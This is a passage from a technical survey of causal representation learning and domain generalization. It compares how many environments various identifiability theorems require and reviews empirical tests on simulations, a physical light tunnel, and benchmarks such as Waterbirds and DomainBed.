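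Their experiments include images of coloured balls whose coordinates are the latent variables. With five balls (ten latent variables), the average correlation between learned and true variables was 0.94, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Each intervention supplied 25,000 images and the baseline supplied 250,000. The theorem does not require interventions to shift the means, but these did because training often failed to find the best solution without the shifts.

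von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, also drop the linear Gaussian assumption. They require two different perfect interventions on each latent variable, so 2n environments, but no baseline. Dividing the density of the inputs in one environment by that in its partner cancels the Jacobian and every mechanism except the target's. The ratio is then a function of the target alone. If it always rises or always falls with the target, it is itself a copy of that latent variable on a different scale. With soft interventions, the ratio would also depend on the target's causes.

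The learner must know which two environments form a pair. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that for single-node interventions, knowing the pairs is equivalent to knowing the intervention targets up to relabeling. The interventions are therefore less "unknown" than the title of von Kügelgen and colleagues' paper suggests. For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues do not need to know the pairs if they have a baseline environment and one perfect intervention on each variable, as long as the mechanisms do not match by coincidence.

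### When many mechanisms change at once

A new hospital may have different patients, treatments and equipment, so more than one mechanism usually changes. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) allows every mechanism to change in every environment. It assumes that the mixing and the mechanisms are linear and that the noise terms have different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian. If a variable has m direct causes, the vectors of its coefficients on them from m + 1 environments must be affinely independent. ISR-Mean places a similar condition on class means. In a graph of n variables, each variable has at most n − 1 direct causes, so n environments are enough for any such graph.

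These environments determine the graph exactly, but some latent variables remain ambiguous. A variable can be confused with a mixture of itself and one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable affects. In the example with two latent variables, severity is ambiguous because it has no effects, so its direct cause, exposure, trivially meets the condition. If severity also determined the length of a hospital stay, and exposure influenced the stay only through severity, the ambiguity would disappear. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that neither more environments of the same kind nor single-node soft interventions can remove the ambiguity.

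Environments that change the mechanisms of all the latent variables can be more informative than environments that change only one. Jin and Syrgkanis need on the order of n² single-node soft interventions in the worst case to reach the same result. In simulations with five to ten latent variables and at least as many random environments, their algorithm recovered the exact graph for about 80 percent of the models.

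Ng and colleagues extend this approach to nonlinear mixing and nonlinear mechanisms with additive Gaussian noise. They recover the whole graph, with the same ambiguity in the latent variables, but need more environments. Their first condition alone requires 2n + 1 environments, plus one for each pair of latent variables that are directly linked or share a direct effect. For a chain of 100 latent variables, each causing the next, this comes to 300 environments. A further condition on third derivatives raises the number again.

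In *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) consider environments that each target an unknown subset of the latent variables, as when a drug meant for one gene also affects others. They show how to combine these into artificial environments that each target a single latent variable. Suppose three environments target the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and let r_i be the change in log density due to the intervention on latent variable i. The environments' log densities then differ from the baseline's by r_1 + r_2, r_2 + r_3 and r_1 + r_3. Adding the first and third sums, subtracting the second and halving the result gives r_1.

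The theorem for multi-node interventions holds only if intervening on a given variable always produces the same new mechanism, regardless of which other variables are targeted. It also requires n linearly independent sets of targets, and so at least n environments besides the baseline. Targeting several variables at once therefore doesn't reduce the number of environments the theorem needs. Perfect interventions again allow full recovery of the latent variables when the noise is additive, while soft interventions leave each latent variable mixed with the variables upstream of it.

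### Logarithmic counts

If the learner can observe the causal variables directly, randomizing many of them at once greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all causal relations among N variables, and that no smaller number works in every case. Each experiment may randomize any set of variables independently. The result assumes no hidden variables, no selection bias and no feedback loops. For a hundred variables, this means eight experiments, rounding up, compared with 99 if each experiment randomizes only one variable.

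With a binary code, eight experiments can reveal the direct links among 100 variables and their directions. Each variable gets a number from 0 to 99, written with seven binary digits. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomizes only one of them and can reveal the direction of an effect between them. An eighth experiment randomizes nothing and shows which variables are directly linked. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) states conditions of this kind for each pair of variables and notes that no experiment needs to manipulate more than half of the variables.

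Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, show that under linear mixing and do-interventions, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of latent variables. For any two latent variables, some environment must fix the first but not the second, and another must fix the second but not the first. A fixed variable has zero variance, but a mixture has zero variance only if every variable in it is fixed. The true latent variables therefore have zero variance in more environments than any mixture of them, and the method looks for the representation whose variables have zero variance most often. For example, with three latent variables and two fixed in each environment, the inputs from each environment lie on a line whose direction is one column of the mixing matrix.

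Bing and colleagues give the minimum number of environments for n latent variables as 2⌈log₂ n⌉, which is 14 for a hundred variables. Fewer can be enough, and their own example uses three environments where the formula gives four. The condition holds if the set of environments that fix one latent variable never contains the set for another. Nine environments yield 126 different sets of four, none of which contains another, so nine are enough for a hundred latent variables.

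Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, add recovery of the causal graph and error bounds for finite samples. They assume linear mechanisms, and the learner does not know the intervention targets. In each environment, the inputs vary only within the space spanned by the mixing columns of the variables that are free to move. The algorithm infers the targets from the dimensions in which these spaces overlap. It then finds each latent variable's column by intersecting the spaces of all environments in which that variable is free. To recover the graph, it needs two versions of the baseline environment whose noise variances differ by a different factor for each latent variable.

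The error in the estimated mixing falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. The only earlier bound Lee and colleagues know of, which is for single-node interventions, falls as the inverse fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as much.

This matches the logarithmic growth for observed variables. Lee and colleagues note that no method can do better in general, since logarithmically many interventions are necessary even when the learner observes every variable and knows every target. However, the method requires interventions that hold variables constant. If they only reduced a variable's variance, the inputs would still vary in every direction and the intersections would contain no information about the targets. Nonlinear mixing is another obstacle. Buchholz and colleagues show that do-interventions on single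 latent variables do not determine a general mixing even up to a linear map.

The table compares the numbers of environments for a hundred latent variables, including any baseline.

| Theorem | Mixing | Mechanisms | Changes between environments | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | 101 |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear Gaussian | One perfect intervention per variable | 101 |
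| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Unrestricted | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | 200 |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian | Any mechanisms | 100 |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear | Additive Gaussian noise | Any mechanisms | More than 300 for a chain |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Additive noise | Perfect interventions on several variables | 101 |
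| Bing and colleagues | Linear | Unrestricted | Do-interventions on several variables | 9 |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Do-interventions on several variables | 11 |

### Whether domain generalization needs fewer interventions

A learner that only has to avoid spurious features doesn't need to separate greenery from fences or know which affects the other. The linear model shows how much this weaker aim saves. Suppose the spurious latent variables are independent of the invariant ones within each class, though they may affect each other, and interventions change only the variances of their noise terms. If an intervention changes one noise variance by δ, the covariance matrix of the inputs within a class changes by

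δ·vvᵀ,

where v is the total effect of that noise on the inputs, both directly and through other latent variables. This matrix has rank 1, so a single-node intervention reveals one direction of the spurious subspace. Finding the whole subspace takes d_s interventions and a baseline.

With ten invariant and a hundred spurious latent variables, single-node interventions thus require 101 environments to separate the two groups and 111 to recover every variable. The difference is small because most of the variables are spurious. With a hundred invariant and five spurious variables, separating the groups would require 6 environments and recovering every variable would require 106.

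The number of environments needed falls much further if one intervention changes the noise of all the spurious variables. Two environments are then enough to find the whole subspace, as in ISR-Cov, but not to recover the individual variables. The spurious variables could be rescaled and rotated without changing the fit to the baseline, and changing every variance at once may not determine a unique set of axes.

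Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) observe in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* that soft multi-node interventions often leave some property of certain latent variables unchanged, such as the variance or the range of possible values. They prove that, in several settings, an autoencoder with a constraint on such a property can separate these stable variables from the rest. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) describes this as identifying a block of variables, which means recovering the group without separating its members.

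The two aims require different environments. Full recovery generally requires every latent variable's mechanism to change, whereas *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that the block approach requires a fixed subset of latent variables that no environment targets. If an animal's shape arises in the same way in every country, the photographs may be enough to separate shape from background, but the lower bound of Squires and colleagues implies that they may not determine the individual aspects of shape.

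Full recovery is more useful when the label's causes shift between environments. A method that keeps only stable variables discards those causes, as feature matching discards age in the earlier two-hospital example. A learner with the causal graph would identify age as a cause of illness and keep it.

### Natural environments and clean interventions

Hospitals, countries and years rarely resemble single-node perfect interventions. Jin and Syrgkanis explain that an experimenter who doesn't know the latent variables can hardly target just one of them, and that even a well-targeted intervention may not remove the influence of a variable's causes. They add that some interventions on single cells combine hard and soft effects or even reverse a causal arrow. Ng and colleagues note that techniques such as RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity, are usually soft interventions.

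The stronger assumptions also have their best support in genetics. Lee and colleagues cite experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb several genes at once, which provides the varied sets of targets their theorem needs. Squires and colleagues suggest selecting drugs that act on a single mechanism, and they propose a statistical test of that assumption. In their model, a single-node intervention changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2, so a higher rank means that more than one mechanism changed.

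Comparable control is possible in a physical apparatus or in environments designed for an agent, but not in existing hospitals. Hospital data may not include a baseline, and no hospital holds half of its patients' characteristics constant. The results of Jin and Syrgkanis and of Ng and colleagues fit such data better, but the number of environments they require grows at least in proportion to the number of latent variables.

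These theorems all also assume that the mixing never changes. A new scanner violates this assumption if it alters how a given patient appears in the image. One could treat the scanner's settings as additional latent variables, but then the environments must vary those settings sufficiently too. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) concludes that changes across environments can identify a representation only if the model restricts which parts of the mechanisms and of the measurement process may change.

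## Controlled tests in which the true features are known

In a simulation, researchers choose which features are invariant, so they can check whether a method finds them. The theorems assume unlimited data and exact equalities between environments, so researchers also use simulations to test whether a method still works with a few thousand examples or when an assumption is slightly wrong. Because researchers also choose how the simulated environments differ, these tests cannot show whether real hospitals or countries differ in the way a theorem assumes.

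Results on simulated features mostly agree with the theorems, but results on altered images are harder to interpret. Three methods for recovering latent causes largely failed when tested on a simple physical apparatus.

### Linear Unit-Tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, published six small linear problems for comparing methods. Example 1 is a regression whose inputs include causes and effects of the label. Example 2 is a classification task, telling cows from camels when most backgrounds match the animal. In Example 3, the spurious features separate the two classes much more widely than the invariant ones do, but their class means are random and differ between environments. The other three problems are copies of these in which a random rotation mixes all the inputs.

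By default, each problem has five invariant dimensions, five spurious dimensions and three environments with 10,000 training examples each. For the test, the researchers shuffle the spurious features among the examples so that these features no longer predict the label. They also train an "oracle" on shuffled data to show how well a predictor can do without spurious features.

With three environments, no method came close to the oracle on Examples 2 and 3. On Example 2, IRMv1 had error rates of 43, 50 and 42 percent in the three test environments, while the oracle made no errors. A classifier that used only the background would have these same error rates, given the proportions of animals and backgrounds in the simulation, so IRMv1 had apparently learned nothing about the animals. It did better on Example 1, with a mean squared error of 11.98 in one environment, compared with 11.27 for the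 oracle and 14.25 for ERM.

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from 2 to 10. On Example 3, IRMv1 approached the oracle at about six environments, which is the number the theory requires (d_s + 1).

IRMv1 may have performed worse than it could have because the settings were chosen for the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments, where the spurious features still predict the label. This is realistic, since domain generalization allows no test data, but it favours a weak IRM penalty. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021), another controlled study, found that IRMv1 itself can also be unstable under small changes to the optimal regressor.

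Wang and colleagues tested subspace recovery (ISR) on the four classification problems, with 2 to 10 environments and 50 random seeds. On Example 3 and its rotated copy, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once there were more than five environments, as its theorem predicts, whereas IRM needed more environments.

Example 3 is unsuitable for testing ISR-Cov because the spurious features have the same variance in every environment, so the covariance matrices differ only by sampling noise. Wang and colleagues therefore made a variant in which the parameter for the spread of the spurious features varies between 0.1 and 0.3. On this variant, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two or more environments, while the other methods did about as well as on the original example.

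These results show that 10,000 examples per environment can be enough for both algorithms when the data follow the assumed model.

Both ISR algorithms also matched the oracle on Example 2 with few environments, although the theorem for ISR-Mean requires six because there are five spurious dimensions. Fewer are enough here because all five background features have the same mean, +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and only the share of matching backgrounds changes between environments. The spurious class mean moves only along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which two environments are enough to identify. The other four spurious directions contain only noise that does not help predict the label.

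Wang and colleagues left the two regression problems out of this test. In Example 1, the variance of the causes changes between environments, which violates ISR's assumptions. The problems they did use keep the distribution of the invariant features fixed within each class, so the results do not show how well ISR works when that assumption is slightly wrong.

### Feature matching on Gaussian data and noisy digits

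Chen and colleagues tested iterative feature matching (IFM) on Gaussian data with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, using 3 to 15 training environments of 1,000 examples each. They generated the spurious covariances entirely at random, leaving out the arbitrary part that the theorem allows an adversary to choose. A classifier that used only the invariant features would be about 96 percent accurate.

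For a given number of environments, IFM had the highest test accuracy. Both IFM and CORAL needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. These results support the claim that matching can work with fewer than d_s + 1 environments (33 here). The experiment does not test whether the required number grows logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions, because that number was held fixed.

The experiment also provides no evidence that each round needs new environments, although the proof depends on using them. A version of IFM that matched all environments in every layer did at least as well as one that used different environments in each layer. Chen and colleagues recommend separate batches of environments to save computation.

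Their other data set, Noised MNIST, adds a row of 28 random pixels to each image of a handwritten digit. They divided 60,000 images into 12 groups and split each group into a training and a test environment. In training, each digit has its own average noise pattern, which is the same in every environment, while the covariance of the noise varies between environments. In the test environments, each image gets the noise pattern of a randomly chosen digit, so a network that relies on the noise makes mistakes.

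For these images, Chen and colleagues extended CORAL to match every layer of the network, not only the last. They used this instead of IFM because matching features without labels would not extract information about the digits. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Method | One layer (width 24) | Three layers (128, 50, 24) | Three layers (24, 24, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6 | 56.0 | 62.1 |
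| IRM | 59.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| CORAL, different environments in each layer | 69.1 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| CORAL, all environments in every layer | 69.1 | 77.9 | 70.4 |

Matching every layer raised accuracy by 12.7 points in the network with narrowing layers, but only by about 3 points in the network with equal widths. This fits the idea behind IFM, which removes some dimensions in each round. The gain is smaller when measured against the best last-layer matching result, 69.1 percent in the one-layer network. Small networks usually classify clean MNIST digits with more than 95 percent accuracy, so the best network, at 77.9 percent, probably still relied on the noise.

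Chen and colleagues chose the settings for every method by test accuracy, which would be impossible in a real application. The reported accuracies are therefore optimistic, and the procedure favours methods with more settings to tune. ERM had four candidate learning rates, while CORAL had 16 combinations of learning rate and penalty. The extra combinations are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two on Noised MNIST, because IRM also had 16 and did no better than ERM.

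The error bars, about one percentage point, come from five training runs on the same data. They do not measure how much the results would vary with a new random draw of environments, which is the randomness the IFM theorem is about.

### Diversity, sample size and search

In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, greater diversity and more data each raised the share of selected features that were truly invariant. The table shows these results, averaged over ten random seeds, alongside those for two other conditions.

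| Change | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Number of examples from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Invariant dimensions from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that diversity had the largest effect, but their table compares a sixfold increase in diversity, γ, with a tenfold increase in the number of examples. By their 1/γ² rule, the sixfold increase should help as much as collecting 36 times as many examples. The results agree with the theory that both diversity and sample size matter, but they do not test the exponent in that rule.

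With the amount of data fixed, accuracy also rose steadily from simple filtering to greedy selection, to beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step, and to exhaustive search. The fast methods therefore missed information in the data. The advantage of exhaustive search noted earlier, up to 27-fold in the number of examples, required comparing 4,845 sets of four features. These problems are not the ones used in the hardness proof, so the gap between the fast methods and exhaustive search illustrates the theorem but doesn't confirm it.

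Zhou and colleagues also ran tests on a version of Colored MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in percent for γ = 0.4. Adv-Color explicitly suppresses colour information, and the oracle is a network trained on grey images.

| Training images | ERM | IRM | Adv-Color | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 82.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 |

With more data, IRM's gap to the oracle narrowed from 10 points to 2. But ERM's gap also narrowed, from 13 points to 3, so most of the improvement did not come from learning invariance. The task is also much easier than the original Colored MNIST, on which ERM did far worse than chance.

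The results for different levels of diversity raise another doubt. Zhou and colleagues changed γ by varying how much the link between colour and label differed between training environments, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

| Diversity γ | Training images | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group | Advantage of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 54% | 61% | 7 points |
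| 0.4 | 1,000 | 69% | 76% | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 76% | 84% | 8 points |

At γ = 0, the link is equally strong in all training environments, so IRM's constraint does not rule out using colour. IRM was still 7 points better than ERM, perhaps because its penalty also acts as a general regularizer. Its advantage was almost the same when the environments differed strongly. Both methods were more accurate when the environments were more diverse, but there is little sign that IRM benefited more than ERM.

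### A physical test with a light tunnel

Recovering latent causes is a much more demanding goal, and researchers had tested methods for it mainly on simulated data that met the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three of these methods on a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera that photographs the light. Two polarizing filters between the lamp and the camera dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between the filters. Other sensors measure light intensity, the filters' angles and the lamp's current.

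The experimenters control five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. A method succeeds if it recovers these settings from the images and sensor readings. An ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels could recover all five from new images, so the images contain enough information.

A computer drew the settings from a causal model that satisfied each method's assumptions, so the test covers only the mixing (the process that turns settings into images), not whether real causes follow such models. To find out why methods failed, Gamella and colleagues also ran them on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

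The method of Buchholz and colleagues represented approaches that learn from interventions. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, including one environment for an intervention on each setting. A second method, CITRIS, learns from image sequences labeled with the setting the experimenters intervened on at each step. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Score | Ideal value | Real images | Simulated images |
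|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: correlation with the true settings | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: fit (R²) between each learned variable and its own setting | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest fit with a different setting | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The method of Buchholz and colleagues worked fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where each run produced a very different causal graph. Since it had the same number of images in both cases, a shortage of data alone cannot explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues blame noise. The method assumes that the same settings always produce exactly the same image, but the lamp flickers, the camera adds errors, and the polarizers change the strength of both effects. Buchholz and colleagues' theory can be extended to noise that is simply added to the image,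 but the noise in the tunnel is more complicated. The method may have failed because it has to detect small changes caused by interventions, which noise can hide.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of images, so noise cannot be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues could not determine the cause. They left out a procedure from the original CITRIS experiments that uses the true settings to select the best model, because a real user would not have those settings.

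The third method looks for information shared by different sets of measurements. It recovered the three colours from the camera images together with the current and light readings. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from the images together with the angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost perfectly. The part of the network that processed the images had not learned to extract the angles, although the same architecture could do so when trained with labels. Results on simulated images were similar, which again suggests that the problem was training rather than noise.

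Gamella and colleagues later corrected the paper after discussions with researchers including Francesco Locatello. The corrections mainly clarify that different settings always produce different images, and correct an error about the score used for the third method. Gamella and colleagues also made the wording more cautious. In the proceedings abstract, they described the tunnel as a system "where these methods are expected to work" and wrote that all three failed to recover the settings. In the revised abstract, they write that the tunnel "satisfies the basic problem setup" and that the methods "fail to consistently recover" the settings.

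The theorems assume unlimited data, a perfect optimizer and, for Buchholz and colleagues, noise-free mixing, so the failures do not contradict them. The failures show that a small departure from these conditions can greatly affect the results. A method that fails in such a simple setting will probably also fail on hospital images, but one that succeeds in the tunnel may still fail elsewhere.

The test provides less evidence about domain generalization itself, because none of the methods had to predict a label in a new environment. A method could confuse the individual settings and still separate invariant from spurious features as groups. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) comes closer to testing domain generalization, with regression experiments on sensor readings and images from the tunnel. Such tests are possible because the tunnel's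 causal structure is known and experimenters can intervene on 32 of its 41 variables.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, used tunnel data to test a classifier for cases in which even the relation between the causes and the label changes. Their method relies on some effect of the label that responds to it in the same way in every environment. Suppose that, for given values of the other inputs, a sensor averages 10 for one label and 20 for the other. If it averages 13 at those values in a new environment, the first label must have a probability of 70 percent there. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently outperformed the alternatives they tried, including other invariance-based methods. But it needs unlabelled data from the new environment, so the result concerns domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

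Simulated scenes offer more variety than the tunnel. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames with known causes, including scenes of robots and road traffic. These scenes look more like data from real applications, but they lack the natural noise of a physical camera. That noise appears to be why the method of Buchholz and colleagues failed in the tunnel.

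## Tests on pretrained features and standard benchmarks

Linear methods such as ISR cannot work directly on a photograph's pixels, because pixels are not a linear mixture of meaningful features. But the last layer of a deep network is linear, because it computes weighted sums of the features that the earlier layers extract. Researchers can therefore freeze the earlier layers, treat their output as the input x of the linear theory, and replace only the last layer.

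On three data sets with a known spurious feature, this greatly improved accuracy on the examples that networks handled worst, but simpler methods that used the same labels often did better. On benchmarks with natural environments, methods designed for domain generalization have had little or no consistent advantage over ERM, although these benchmarks probably do not test for harmful spurious features.

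### Replacing the last layer

Wang and colleagues tested ISR on three data sets in 2022. Waterbirds places photographs of water birds and land birds on separate backgrounds, which usually match the bird's habitat. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair when few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions.

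The label and the spurious feature together divide each data set into groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a water bird on land. A classifier that relies on the background can fail on this group and still have high average accuracy, so researchers report accuracy on the worst group.

The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a standard network, ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.
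2. Use its hidden layers to compute features for all training examples (2,048 per image for ResNet-50), then reduce their number by principal component analysis.
3. Find the spurious directions with ISR-Mean or ISR-Cov and shrink the features along them. Wang and colleagues did this instead of removing the directions completely, to avoid numerical problems.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the result. In some cases, adapting the network's original last layer also worked well.

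The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs. Reweighting gives small groups more weight in training, and GroupDRO minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Data set | Training method | Original last layer | After ISR-Mean | After ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
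| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

ISR raised the accuracy of the ERM networks by 7 to 33 points, but none of them reached the accuracy of GroupDRO without ISR. Applying ISR to the GroupDRO networks changed their accuracy by less than 3 points, and on Waterbirds ISR-Mean lowered it slightly.

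Wang and colleagues write that average accuracy stayed about the same. This was mostly true, but ISR-Cov reduced the average accuracy of the ERM networks on CelebA from 95.1 to 90.1 percent.

ISR does not require retraining the whole network, as GroupDRO does, and it can work with fewer environment labels. On Waterbirds, ISR-Cov still reached 80.9 percent when only half of the training images had these labels.

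### Environments defined by the spurious feature

These gains provide little support for the theorems about the number of environments. Each data set had two environments, so ISR-Mean could identify only one spurious dimension. The theorem would therefore apply only if backgrounds varied along a single direction in the network's features, and Wang and colleagues had no independent evidence that they did.

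The environments were also defined by the spurious feature itself, unlike hospitals or countries. In Waterbirds, the difference between the average water bird over water and over land is a direct estimate of how the background affects the pretrained features. Shrinking the features along that direction removes a spurious feature that the analyst has already labelled, so it does not show that ISR can discover an unknown one from differences between natural environments.

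This way of defining environments also violates the linear Gaussian model's assumption that class proportions are the same in every environment, since water birds are much more common in the water environment. The model also assumes that, within each class, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. This is plausible for Waterbirds, because the birds and backgrounds come from separate collections, but less plausible for CelebA, where blond men and blond women may differ in hair length and style.

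The test images show the same two kinds of background as the training images, in different proportions, so the tests also did not include a new environment. A guarantee of domain generalization would cover kinds of background absent from training.

Finally, ISR-Cov may have had very little data for some of its estimates. If it used the water birds, it estimated one of its two covariance matrices from only 56 images, so that matrix has a rank of at most 55, however many features the network produces. The accuracy of 82.5 percent shows that the method can be useful under these conditions, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not explain why.

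### Simpler uses of the same labels

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a direct comparison between ISR and a simpler method. They used fixed features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and varied only how they fitted the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| Last layer | Ordinary weights | Reweighted groups |
|---|---|---|
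| Linear classifier | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| ISR-Mean | 71.8 | 85.1 |
| ISR-Cov | 55.8 | 83.3 |

Shrinking the background direction with ISR-Mean raised accuracy by 19 points. Reweighting the groups raised it by about 30 points without any search for a spurious subspace. After reweighting, ISR-Mean added less than 3 points. ISR-Cov, which had been the better method for ERM features, made little difference here.

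Reweighting works because, when all four groups have equal total weight, birds over water make up half the weight of each class, so the background no longer provides information about the class. This argument requires a group label for each example and enough examples in the smallest group, but it does not require the bird features to have equal covariance matrices in both environments.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the same idea. It keeps the features learned by ERM and fits a new last layer to held-out data in which all groups are equally common. Wang and colleagues, who extended the method in 2023, acknowledge that it matches or outperforms leading methods such as GroupDRO. The result suggests that ERM often learns the invariant features but gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

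*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) reports that balanced groups contribute most to the benefit of last-layer retraining, although balancing only the classes also gives a significant gain. The paper also proposes retraining on examples where the final network and an earlier version of it disagree. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percent over class-balanced retraining and used less than 3 percent of the held-out class labels.

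Retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out data come from the same imbalanced training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that this is mainly because the held-out data have better group balance, and that two recent methods that don't use group labels succeed by balancing the groups implicitly. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that held-out data counteract neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features for each class to gather around a single point late in training.

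Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly argued in their 2022 work on domain-adjusted regression that ERM features may already be sufficient for domain generalization. According to Wang and colleagues, the method transforms each environment's features separately so that one predictor is nearly optimal in all of them. For example, if one hospital's scanner doubled the scale of every feature, dividing that hospital's features by two would let it share a predictor with the others.

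ISR discards a feature whose distribution within a class changes, whereas an adjustment of this kind may be able to keep it. However, a new hospital provides no data for estimating its transformation, so the learner must assume something about how that hospital relates to the training hospitals.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Hospitals, countries and image styles are more natural environments than the two backgrounds in Waterbirds. To compare methods on such data, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven data sets and nine baseline algorithms. In its experiments, carefully implemented ERM matched the best published results on all seven data sets.

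Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the inconsistent results of earlier research partly to differences in how researchers chose settings. They argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings.

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, uses naturally occurring shifts in images, text and other data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarizes the WILDS results as showing no consistent advantage for IRM and several other methods over standard training.

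Such benchmarks rarely satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so these results do not contradict the theorems. PACS, one of the DomainBed data sets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. With three environments, the guarantee for ISR-Mean covers two spurious dimensions. ISR-Multiclass could in principle identify 14, because each of the seven classes provides two differences. But changing a photograph into a sketch removes colour and texture from every class, so the classes probably provide largely the same information.

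Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that data sets such as Waterbirds have strong shifts in a few dimensions, which simple methods can detect, while DomainBed has subtler shifts in many dimensions. They did not measure the number of dimensions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports similar results for small networks trained on frozen features from ResNet-18, an image model. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the environment left out of training. VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments, and CIRCE, like feature matching, makes features independent of the environment within each class.

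| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| VREx | 62.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| CIRCE | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

Behnam and Wang propose SaCRL, a method that considers three kinds of invariance and mainly penalizes violations of the one the data most nearly satisfy. It performed best on all three data sets, but they chose the strength of its penalty by accuracy on the test environment. They trained the whole network in only a single test, with photographs as the new environment, and accuracy was 95.0 percent for SaCRL, 95.1 for ERM and 95.2 for IRM.

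Some competing methods may also have been poorly tuned. IRM reached only 21 percent accuracy on Behnam and Wang's version of Colored MNIST, compared with the 67 percent that Arjovsky and colleagues reported on theirs. SaCRL reached 45 percent on Behnam and Wang's version, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

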